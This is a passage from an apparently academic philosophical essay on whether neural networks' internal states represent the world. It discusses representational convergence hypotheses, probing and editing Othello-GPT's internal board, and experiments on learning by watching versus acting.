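The second premise is true for many pairs of languages, but the first seems to be false. Suppose a second machine uses the same probabilities as the one that produced random strings in the world without tea, but prints numbers instead of words. Two learners, one trained on each machine's output, would end up with clouds of the same shape, and we could extract an excellent dictionary from them even though neither text is about anything. The extraction works because the expressions are related to each other in the same way on both sides, and inferential semantics consists of such relations.

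Real languages contain similar cases. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" has almost the same place in English as its translation does in Portuguese, near the words for serpents and monsters. A program can pair the two words correctly even though there are no dragons for either word to refer to.

The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Nobody arranged for English and Spanish to have similar patterns of words, so the similarity needs explaining. The obvious explanation is that speakers of both languages live among horses and saddles and talk about them. (They also share human bodies and interests, and translate each other's books, which must account for some of the similarity.) So the success of dictionary extraction is good evidence that text carries a lot of information about the world. But this is information in the sense of covariance, so a critic who thinks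 covariance isn't enough for content can accept this whole argument.

Søgaard also claims empirical support only for a weak kind of referential semantics, which is a relation to some representation of the world, such as the states of an image network. The strong kind is a relation to the world itself. But alignment works equally well in both directions, so if the state for the word "horse" weakly refers to a picture state because the two match, the picture state also weakly refers to the word state. Ordinary reference isn't symmetric in this way, since horses don't refer to the word "horse".

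Structure can be excellent evidence of what something refers to without being what makes it refer. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, without a bilingual text, relying heavily on the patterns in which its signs occurred. Those patterns allowed him to find out what the tablets meant, but the tablets already had their meanings because scribes had used the signs to record sheep and oil. Similarly, a diver who matched the octopus's states with ours would show that they carry a recoverable pattern, but whether they were already about coconuts would depend on what gives a state its content.

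### Are networks converging on one structure?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed an explanation of why separate networks can have matching structures. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. In the hypothesis, pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and larger networks get closer to representing the reality that produces them.

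Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others whose images were most similar in a vision network and the ten whose captions were most similar in a language model, then counted how many were on both lists. The overlap tended to be larger for more capable language models.

Huh and colleagues also offered an idealised proof, which uses pointwise mutual information, as in the tea and coffee example. The proof assumes that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. The pictures of two events then occur together exactly as often as the sentences about them do, so pictures and sentences have the same table of mutual information. Networks that learn this table will learn the same representations, up to a rotation.

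The assumption is very strong. The horse statue is one exception, and the phrase "a horse in a field" is another, because it describes millions of different scenes. Ramidi and Scharp add that many texts and pictures don't record events at all, which is why networks can share a structure for dragons. They accept that separate networks share a structure, but reject the claim that this structure represents reality at its most fundamental level.

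The evidence for convergence has also turned out to be less secure than it looked. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores go up with the size of the networks even when there is nothing to find. One reason is width, the number of features in each vector. Take two unrelated networks with d₁ and d₂ features, and compare them on n items. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance between a feature from one network and a feature from the other will rarely be exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). Squares can't cancel out, so the expected total is

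d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Scores that depend on this total, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), therefore have a higher chance level for wider networks. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, which is about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

The other reason is that deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

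Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling one network's items, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole comparison many times. Let τ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If s is the real score and 1 is the highest possible, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

For example, a pair of wide networks might score 0.40 with a τ of 0.34, while a pair of narrower networks scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.20. The wide pair has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is only 0.09, compared with 0.125 for the narrower pair.

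They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbouring items also didn't match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the whole pattern of distances. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

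*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) ranks the various tests by strength. If two networks have the same distances between items, they must also have the same order of distances from smallest to largest, and if they have the same order, each item must have the same nearest neighbours in both. The reverse doesn't hold. Squaring every distance in a network, for example, would keep each item's neighbours but could lower the network's CKA with the original. So researchers who use different tests can reach different conclusions about the same networks without any of them having made a mistake.

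Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The value of τ for a best match depends mostly on whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, and this needn't be the pair with the best real match. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, calibration can remove a trend that is real. They measured the trend as the correlation of CKA with language-model size, using the best match over layers, in four families of models:

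| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the layers in advance and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence on the whole pattern of distances is still an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three model sizes each, so neither trend is statistically secure. Scaling the vectors in a simpler way reversed the BLOOMZ trends at middle layers, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours. So even agreement about neighbours may not grow with model size as reliably as the Aristotelian hypothesis suggests.

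Both hypotheses are about whether agreement grows. Whether two networks refer to the same things depends more on how much they agree now, and they don't agree much on individual pictures and captions. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language networks on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. The typical overlap among ten nearest neighbours was 9.1% in the smallest set and 0.85% in the largest. The overlap in the largest set is about 14 times what chance would produce, but it amounts to one shared neighbour for every twelve items.

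The overlap fell partly because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so the test requires finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed roughly stable. Still, the networks seem to be much more alike in grouping a farm animal with other farm animals than in which of those animals they place nearest to it. This fits Roads and Love's finding that a pear and an apple are easy to confuse.

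### Can a match fix what a state is about?

Landau and Keren object that even perfect agreement between two networks would leave the disjunction problem unsolved, because both might treat cows in fog as horses. They conclude that the evidence for convergence is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on a lot of data develop similar useful structures.

Landau and Keren see the results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the disjunction problem, because spurious correlations can make large networks seem aligned. Spurious correlation is a different problem, though, since calibration can remove chance agreement, while the disjunction problem arises for agreement that is real.

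A structuralist can make some progress on the foggy cow by comparing different kinds of system. Fog makes a cow look like a horse, but it doesn't make people write about cows as if they were horses. An image network's horse state may therefore include foggy cows, while a text network's state for "horse" doesn't. When we match the two systems as a whole, the image network's state goes with "horse", because no word has the role of "horse or cow in fog". We can then count the response to the foggy cow as a departure from the state's usual role. Roads and Love found some support for this idea. Adding noise to an image system reduced its alignment strength with text from about 0.99 to 0.85. Using five noisy image systems together brought it back to about 0.95, because mistakes that differ between systems tend to cancel out.

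Comparing the systems doesn't remove mistakes they share. People write "the horse in the square" about a statue, so text and pictures may both fail to separate statues from horses. The standard of correctness also comes from outside the image network. The network would respond identically to the same foggy cow if nobody ever compared it with anything, and we would need a reason to say that a possible comparison with English makes this response a mistake. English has no word for "horse or cow in fog" because its speakers have no use for one, so the standard seems to depend partly on their practices.

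Søgaard also defends a role for structure by arguing against theories that ground content in fine-tuning. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. On such a theory, the fine-tuned model refers to things and the original doesn't, although the two are identical. The theory also implies that if people copy both models many times, some copies will understand language and others won't, with no difference inside them. Søgaard finds this absurd. It is certainly odd, but we accept that a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even though it is identical to a real one. The two sides disagree about whether content is like money in this respect.

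Søgaard's best answer to critics of alignment relies on Shea's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence, which he argues language models meet. They compute with the distances and directions among their vectors, so they are sensitive to relations among their own states, and their success depends on correct inferences about the corresponding relations in the world. He also cites several studies in which models performed better when their structure was closer to that of databases of facts or of models for other languages. In reply to Newman, he adds that the measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so a match isn't trivial. That is right for two networks, because we can calculate distances in both. But horses and saddles have no built-in measure of distance, so the argument about exploitation has to establish which relations in the world count.

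This answer addresses Landau and Keren's concern, because they too want to know how a state contributes to success at a task. But accepting it means giving up the claim that structure is enough by itself. Søgaard concludes that internal structure is a natural way to fix the reference of colour words, while proper names depend more on a chain of speakers who passed them on.

Even for colour words, the evidence about performance doesn't yet show that a model uses the match. More training text might improve a model's performance and also make its structure more widely shared, without either effect causing the other. Testing whether a trained network uses the structure requires changing that structure and seeing whether the network's answers change accordingly.

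## Whether trained networks use the structure they learn

Researchers usually take two steps to test whether a network uses an internal state. First, they train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about that fact. Then they change the activity so that the probe would predict something different, let the network continue, and check whether its output changes to match the new prediction.

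*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the first step with an imagined game of Othello. While you play, a creature outside the window calls out moves, and they are always legal. You look out and see two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the discs on your board. The creature seems to be keeping track of the game and basing its calls on the seeds. But it might have laid them out for some other reason, so the next step is to move one. If its next calls are legal on the board the seeds now show but not on yours, the calls depend on the seeds.

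### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square except the four that are full at the start. It had no information about the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares are neighbours. It trained on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. For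 a second network, trained on championship games, the figure was 5.17%.

To check that the first network hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the network can't be using a look-up table, because the table would have no entries for the missing games. But some positions from those games can also come up after other openings, so not all of them were new to the network.

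Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activity, misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, little better than the 26.7% it misclassified with an untrained network. A more powerful, nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares with the trained network, compared with 25.4% with an untrained one.

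The comparison with an untrained network is important because the moves completely determine the board. A powerful enough probe could compute the board itself from any activity that preserved the moves, and we would wrongly attribute that computation to the network. The same kind of probe does badly on an untrained network, so training must account for much of the probe's success on the trained one.

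### Editing the internal board

Suppose four squares in a row are empty, white, black and empty, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the first square because this traps the white disc. If the black disc were white, nothing in this row would make that move legal. So if the network uses its internal state for that disc, changing only that state from black to white should stop the network from predicting the move.

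Li and colleagues made 2,000 edits of this kind. They adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe reported the new colour, and then did the same in each later layer of the network. One edit wasn't enough, because the next layer could restore the original colour. (This doesn't require the network to notice a mistake. Later layers also draw on activity from earlier moves, which the edit left alone.)

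Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler method. If x is the activity in a layer and p is the direction in which a probe looks for a certain kind of square, they replace x with

x + αp

where α sets the size of the change. They could also use this to remove a disc from the internal board.

Both groups scored the predictions the same way. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

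| Edit | Average errors if predictions stay the same | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: the same, giving a board that no legal game could reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row has the most impressive result because no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards. The network therefore can't have learned which moves usually follow them. It seems to combine the states of separate squares according to something like the rules.

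The network meets the requirement for exploitation because its legal predictions depend on its internal board matching the game. If we edit the internal board without changing the game, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. We can naturally call the edited state an error, and that error explains why the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. The training used no labels or rewards, so the result supports Korbak's view better than the language models he cited do. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat board games as the best case for content from prediction alone.

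The internal board explains only part of the network's success, though. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares were first correct with the layer at which the predicted moves were. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of these are legal moves. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network therefore seems to use both the board and the shortcuts, and the board may explain less of its success at the end of a game than in the middle.

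### "Black" or "mine"?

Nanda and colleagues also discovered why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, but it doesn't encode in a simple way whether the disc is black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. Given m and t, a linear probe can calculate only a sum of the form am + bt + c, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

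black: a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

white: a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding the first pair gives c > 0, and adding the second pair gives c < 0, so no weights can work. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so it could find colours in a network that encodes ownership.

This affects what we should say the states are about. *Mine* seems a better candidate for their content than *black*, which someone might have concluded from the first experiments. An edit on a single turn can't distinguish the two, because changing a disc from black to white on that turn also changes whose disc it is. But Nanda and colleagues add the same "mine" direction whichever player is to move, so it stands for a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. They also found that some parts of the network take in information only from every other move. Researchers choose a probe's labels, so a successful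 probe doesn't show that the network divides up the board in the same way.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the tests to seven kinds of language model, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in what it calls "unsupervised" grounding, and finds that the models learn very similar features of the board. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one design. This agreement is evidence that the models encode the board, but showing that they use what they encode requires something like an edit.

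### Colours, places and dates

Othello is much simpler than the world people write about. Williams discusses several studies of models trained on ordinary text. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts that mentioned colours, such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the distances among the models' resulting states with the distances among the colours in CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional colour space based on human perception. The match was modest but statistically significant.

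Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could use linear probes to recover a landmark's location or an event's date from the activity of Llama-2 and Pythia models when a prompt mentioned the landmark or event. Along certain directions, the activity for an event also lay between the activity for earlier and later events.

The colour result comes from comparing two arrangements, and the results for places and dates come from decoding. Neither method by itself shows that a model uses the match. Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore added an intervention for places. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models, then pushed each model's state for a city towards or away from the state that the probe associated with the city's true position. They tested the effect by asking the model to complete a sentence about which country the city is in.

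Pushing the state away from the true position made the answers much worse, but any disturbance might have done that. Pushing the state towards the true position made the answers slightly better, which random damage would be unlikely to do. This is some evidence that the models use the directions the probes found.

### Which relations have an effect

Editing a single state can show that a network uses that state, but a structural theory also requires the network's processing to respond to relations among its states.

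In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory similarly requires that computations act directly on the relations among a medium's states. However many ways the medium can vary, it contains structural representation only if this condition is met. Othello-GPT's states therefore don't have 512 dimensions of representation just because each consists of 512 numbers. We have to find out which differences among the states affect the network's later processing.

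Li and colleagues plotted the directions that their probes used for the different squares and joined up neighbouring squares. The result looked somewhat like the board's grid, and more so than the jumbled plot from an untrained network. The edits changed what was on a square without changing this arrangement, so they don't show that the network uses the arrangement.

The edits do support a claim about a different structure, the pattern of effects between squares. Li and colleagues changed the state of one square at a time and measured how much this affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones needed to make the move legal, which means that the effects follow the lines of the board. O'Brien and Opie allow causal relations of this sort to ground content, so on their view the relevant structure would be this pattern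 of effects, whether or not a plot of the states looks like a grid.

For language models, Williams's best evidence comes from Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, who studied how models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models add a vector to the current state, which changes the answer from the country to its capital. In an example with invented numbers, if the state for "Poland" is (2, 1) and the added vector is (0, 3), the result is (2, 4), which produces "Warsaw". If the state for "China" is (5, 1), adding the same vector gives (5, 4), which should produce "Beijing".

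Merullo and colleagues added the vector from the question about Poland while the model processed other prompts. This often made the right capital more likely and sometimes made it the model's answer, but it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a model might calculate the difference between its states for "France" and "Paris" and apply that difference to "Poland". If so, its processing would respond to a relation between states. He adds that this would not show that models respond to distance in general, the relation in the colour study.

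### Text or the world?

Even a relation that affects a model's answers may match several things outside the model. Some matches may be coincidences, and others may be by-products of a match with patterns in text, as Williams says may be true of the colours.

To find out which match a system exploits, we need to know what counts as success for it. That is unclear for a model whose inputs and outputs are all text. When it completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", we can say that it has named the capital or that it has produced the most likely next word. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard yet. "Warsaw" would then be wrong as the name of the capital but still right as the most likely next word. Researchers could stipulate the task, but the content of the model's representations would then depend on their choice.

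Williams instead looks at what training selected for. Training on next-word prediction penalises unlikely words, whether or not they make a true sentence, so a model with no other training has the task of producing probable text. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks fine-tuning on human judgements can add the task of giving true answers.

This seems to count against Korbak's claim, which is about prediction. But Williams argues that a system's task doesn't settle which correspondences it exploits. A model might work out a fact as a step towards predicting text. If a passage reads as though its author is bad at geography, for example, the model might start from the real capital and then adjust its prediction towards a likely mistake. It would then succeed at predicting text partly because its internal structure matched the real relation between countries and capitals.

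He proposes an experiment to test this. People often mention Australia together with Sydney, and Nigeria together with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust the states in a layer to fit either the real capitals or these word associations more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. If a closer match with the real capitals improves it more, the model is exploiting that match.

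For a model trained only on prediction, "helps" has to mean that it predicts text better. Suppose that 90% of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 10% with "Sydney". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33

If an edit raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.99, the answer is closer to the truth, but the average loss rises to 0.47. Williams therefore objects that Chen and colleagues scored their models by the wrong standard, because the tests counted true answers although neither model had been fine-tuned on human judgements. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the effects of improving the match with real locations and improving a match with patterns in text.

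This is a good reply to the claim that a text-only system *couldn't* exploit a match with the world, and Williams claims no more than that. The experiment would be informative, but word association is too weak a rival hypothesis. A model could do better than word association by learning what people usually write when they name a capital. This pattern also favours Canberra over Sydney, and it matches the real capitals almost everywhere, so an edit could hardly bring the model's structure closer to one without bringing it closer to the other. The two differ only where most writers are wrong, as in the Kraków case, and there a model predicts text better by following the writers. The experiment might therefore show that a model has a structure for capitals without showing that the structure is about the capitals themselves rather than what writers take them to be.

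A defender could reply that this demands too much, because any state matches many things and we don't usually insist on ruling them all out. But the case for the rat's map was stronger, because the rat gets its food only if the food is where the map puts it. Its success depends on the places themselves, whereas a text predictor's success depends on Canberra only through what people write.

Othello avoids this difficulty because the training games consisted of random legal moves, so predicting the next move well is almost the same task as knowing which moves are legal. But this setup also limits what the case can show. A computer generated the 20 million games, so there were no discs or boards for the network's states to be about. The states match an abstract position, which anyone can calculate from the moves.

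Disc ownership is still more than a pattern of which moves tend to follow which. It isn't included in the list of moves, so the network has to compute it. If the network's states have content, then training on prediction alone can produce content about something that is never explicit in the data. But it doesn't follow that a network trained on text represents coconuts or Canberra, because text doesn't determine the facts about them the way a list of moves determines the board.

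### What a scientist can infer

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) warn in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* that success at "representation learning", the engineering term for a network finding its own useful way of encoding data, doesn't directly establish representationalism. They draw this warning from Phillip Kieval's chapter *Representation Learning Without Representationalism*, which gives a non-representational account of deep learning in science. The engineering term makes it easy to assume that the encoding is a representation in the philosophical sense. Landau and Keren describe a similar shift from engineering language to claims about mental representation in their discussion of convergence between models.

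Representationalism about scientific models is the view that we can learn about something from a model only if the model represents it. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, explains why networks are a difficult case for this view. Scientists who use a traditional model can usually say what its parts stand for. In a simple equation for crop yields, for example, one number might give the effect of rainfall, and scientists can use it to work out what a dry year would do. With a network, they normally just read off the prediction. The network may have tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and a single unit may respond to a strange mixture of features.

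Kieval doesn't think probes and edits remove the difficulty. They may show that a network uses information about some feature and that this information helps cause its predictions. But this explains the network, while scientists wanted to understand the phenomenon it makes predictions about.

We can accept all this and still think that Othello-GPT's states have content. Kieval asks whether people can use a network's internal structure to reason about the world, while the edits test whether the network uses that structure in its own processing. He himself says that the network, not the human inquirer, is the user of what it learns. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) likewise criticises the field for conflating functional and relational senses of "representation", and argues that deep learning models represent their targets in the relational sense, as highly idealised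 models.

The warning does apply to arguments that go straight from a network's performance to content, such as an appeal to GPT-2's success at translation.

Kieval thinks scientists can have better grounds for trusting a network if they design it around what they already know. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has constraints based on the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 3 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, then the first and third can't be more than 7 units apart. A constraint like this gives scientists some reason to expect that the network's internal structure matches the protein, even if they can't interpret that structure.

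Othello-GPT had no built-in knowledge of the board, and Li and colleagues found its internal representation of the board only by looking for it. They could search for it because they knew the correct position after every move and could score each probe and edit against it. Scientists have no such answer to check against when nobody has measured a protein's shape, so a well-chosen design may be their best evidence.

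## What acting adds to watching

Othello-GPT learned to keep track of a board although it never chose a move during training. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein used kittens to test whether an animal can similarly learn to see by watching without acting.

### One kitten walks and the other rides

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other through matching movements, so both got nearly the same visual stimulation. The riding kitten could move its legs, but this had no effect on where it went. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The walkers distinguished the two sides, but the riders showed no sign of doing so.

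In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had just made the kittens reluctant to respond to anything they saw. They let the same kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second, whereas a general reluctance would have affected both.

Boredom is harder to rule out. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues let some kittens that couldn't walk watch toy cars racing on a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid attention to their surroundings learned to distinguish depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to did not. So walking doesn't seem necessary for learning depth. But the kittens watching the cars often moved their heads, so they weren't completely passive.

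Held found that adults wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted if they walked around, but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. Several research groups later found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people adapted without moving at all.

Even if we accept the original result, its implications for content are unclear. The cliff test measures whether a kitten uses what it sees to guide its feet. A rider might fail because its visual states don't represent the drop, or because they do but aren't connected to its legs. A structuralist could accept the second explanation. Bickhard holds that a state represents by preparing an animal for the outcomes of its actions, so he would say that a visual state without that connection doesn't represent the drop.

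### Networks that watch through a child's camera

A network that learns from recorded video is in much the same position as the riding kitten. The picture moves because somebody turned her head, but the network doesn't receive the motor command that turned it.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested what such a network can learn about objects. Their network, V-JEPA, has an encoder that turns video into internal states and a predictor that uses the states for the visible part of a video to predict those for a hidden part. The predictor doesn't have to predict every pixel, so the encoder can leave out details that can't be predicted from the rest of the video.

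The test comes from research on infants. Each pair of videos is the same except that one breaks a physical rule. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The network's "surprise" is the distance between the states it predicted and those the actual video produced. It gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher surprise, so guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on one collection of videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. A network that predicted pixels scored only slightly better than untrained networks.

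A network trained on just 128 hours of video beat chance on the first collection. But when Garrido and colleagues looked at each physical rule separately, trained networks did not do significantly better than untrained ones on collisions, or on the rule that solid things don't pass through one another. They suspect this is because the network receives too few frames per second.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether video from a child's point of view would be better training data. They used SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They also chose a harder test, IntPhys2, which has shifting shadows and some moving cameras.

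| Viewer | Training video | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| Pixel predictor | children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2, a larger successor | about 1.73 million hours of mixed video | 52% |
| People | none | 96% |

Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating what they see to their own movements, and that networks may need a record of movement too. This is reasonable, but they didn't train a network with such a record. The amount of video might also matter, since the child with the most footage contributed only 194 hours, or about 16 days at 12 waking hours a day. But more video can't be the whole answer, because V-JEPA 2 had about 3,700 times as much and did no better. The design of the networks might be the problem.

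The earlier success is more informative because it shows that a system that only watches can learn to anticipate that a hidden ball will reappear, at least in simple scenes. It leaves open whether the network represents the ball. Rolla raised the same question about infants, whose surprise he explained by habit and an unfulfilled anticipation. V-JEPA's training also compares one of its own states with another, so its predictions are checked against something even further removed from the ball than a patch of a photograph would be.

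The head-camera recordings include sound, which matters if we want to use them to test unlabelled learning. Suppose we train a network to match each picture with the words a parent was saying at the time. When the parent says "look at the ball" and a ball is in view, the word "ball" acts as a label for the picture. The label is unreliable, because parents also talk about things that aren't in view, such as lunch or an absent grandmother. But Hutto and Myin could reasonably point out that a network trained this way would have had help from the social practice of naming things.

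### Do spectators sort things as people do?

A system that only watches might still learn to group things much as people do. In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) trained a network on small photographs without labels. They used image augmentation and pushed the network's states for different photographs apart. They showed it ten examples of each of several new categories and averaged its states for each category to get a prototype. They then assigned every further picture to the category with the nearest prototype and recorded which categories this procedure confused.

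If the network often confuses leopards with tigers but rarely with chairs, it has put leopards and tigers close together. Kataoka and colleagues compared these patterns of confusion with 20 broad groups, such as "large carnivores", and with the mistakes 2,750 people made when quickly sorting photographs into ten categories. They report that the patterns matched both well.

The first comparison is described as one with human semantics, but its broad groups came with the collection of photographs, and nobody asked people how similar a leopard is to a tiger. The second comparison does use people's behaviour, but people and networks may confuse two small pictures just because the pictures look alike.

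A learner can still arrive at some familiar groupings without acting. A general reason, given in *Learning About the World by Learning About Images*, is that regularities in images often reflect objects and processes outside them. The engineers' choice of alterations, a weak form of labelling, presumably helped too. But a shared grouping is another match between structures, so it leaves open whether the network's states are about leopards or about leopard-like pictures.

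### A network that wanders at random

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) trained a network with data from a simulated agent that moves around an empty room. The agent chooses its actions at random and sees only the part of the room in front of it. The network receives each view and action, but no words or rewards, and learns to predict its own state for the next view.

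To see whether the network had learned the layout of the room, Fang took 500 of its states and compared every pair. The similarity of two positions was

1 / (1 + |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|)

so positions one step apart score 0.5 and positions three steps apart score 0.25. Fang then calculated Spearman's correlation between these scores and the similarities of the network's states.

In the run that Fang reports in detail, the correlation for position peaked at 0.229 and ended at 0.165. The average over several runs was 0.144, compared with 0.029 for an untrained network. The correlation for the direction the agent was facing stayed between 0.035 and 0.074. Training therefore made the network's states reflect the room, but only slightly. Even the peak for position corresponds to about 5% of the variation in the ranks (0.229² = 0.052).

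Fang concludes that physical interaction can organise a network's states without language. But the agent's random choices don't depend on anything the network has learned, so a recording of the same views and actions would have trained the network equally well.

The network does have one advantage over the riding kitten, because it receives the actions. Suppose the agent is equally likely to turn left, turn right or step forward, and each produces a different view. Without the action, the network can do no better than give each view a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.1. With the action, the loss can fall to zero. Fang didn't train a version of the network without the actions, so we can't tell whether receiving them accounts for the correlations.

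Fang found that it matters where the agent goes. In a building with four rooms and narrow doorways, the agent spent less than 3% of its time outside the first room. A probe for direction was never more than 30% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

### The same experience with a different driver

To isolate the effect of control, we need two learners that get the same data, with only one of them deciding what to do. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this version of the carousel for programs that play Atari video games. They paired networks that had the same design but different random starting settings. The active network played, and both trained on the resulting pictures, actions and rewards in the same order. When each network then played by itself, the passive one generally did much worse, a pattern that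 held across 57 games.

Each network estimates how many points every possible move will lead to, then usually plays the move with the highest estimate. For example, in some position moving left might really lead to 5 points and moving right to 2. The active network starts with estimates of 4 for left and 1 for right, while the passive network starts with 4 and 6. The active network keeps moving left, so the shared data bring both networks' estimates for left up to 5. But the data contain very few moves to the right, so the passive network may still estimate 6 points for that move. When it gets to play, it moves right and gets 2 points. If it had been playing all along, it would have made this mistake early and corrected it.

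The active network does make some random moves, which provide a little evidence about moving right. But a network uses the same settings to estimate many different moves, so it can wrongly extend what it learned from common moves to rare ones. In one experiment, both networks started with the same trained settings, but the passive one rapidly got worse at all but the easiest games. When the passive network generated 10% to 20% of its training data itself, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

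Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found a similar gap in programs that also learn a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change. They used 31 tasks, most with simulated robots. Passive programs did worse than active ones when the data came from a program trying to complete the task. They generally matched or overtook the active program when it had collected the data by seeking out situations that its world model predicted badly. But pure exploration made the hardest tasks harder for both active and passive programs to learn, because much of the data was irrelevant to the task.

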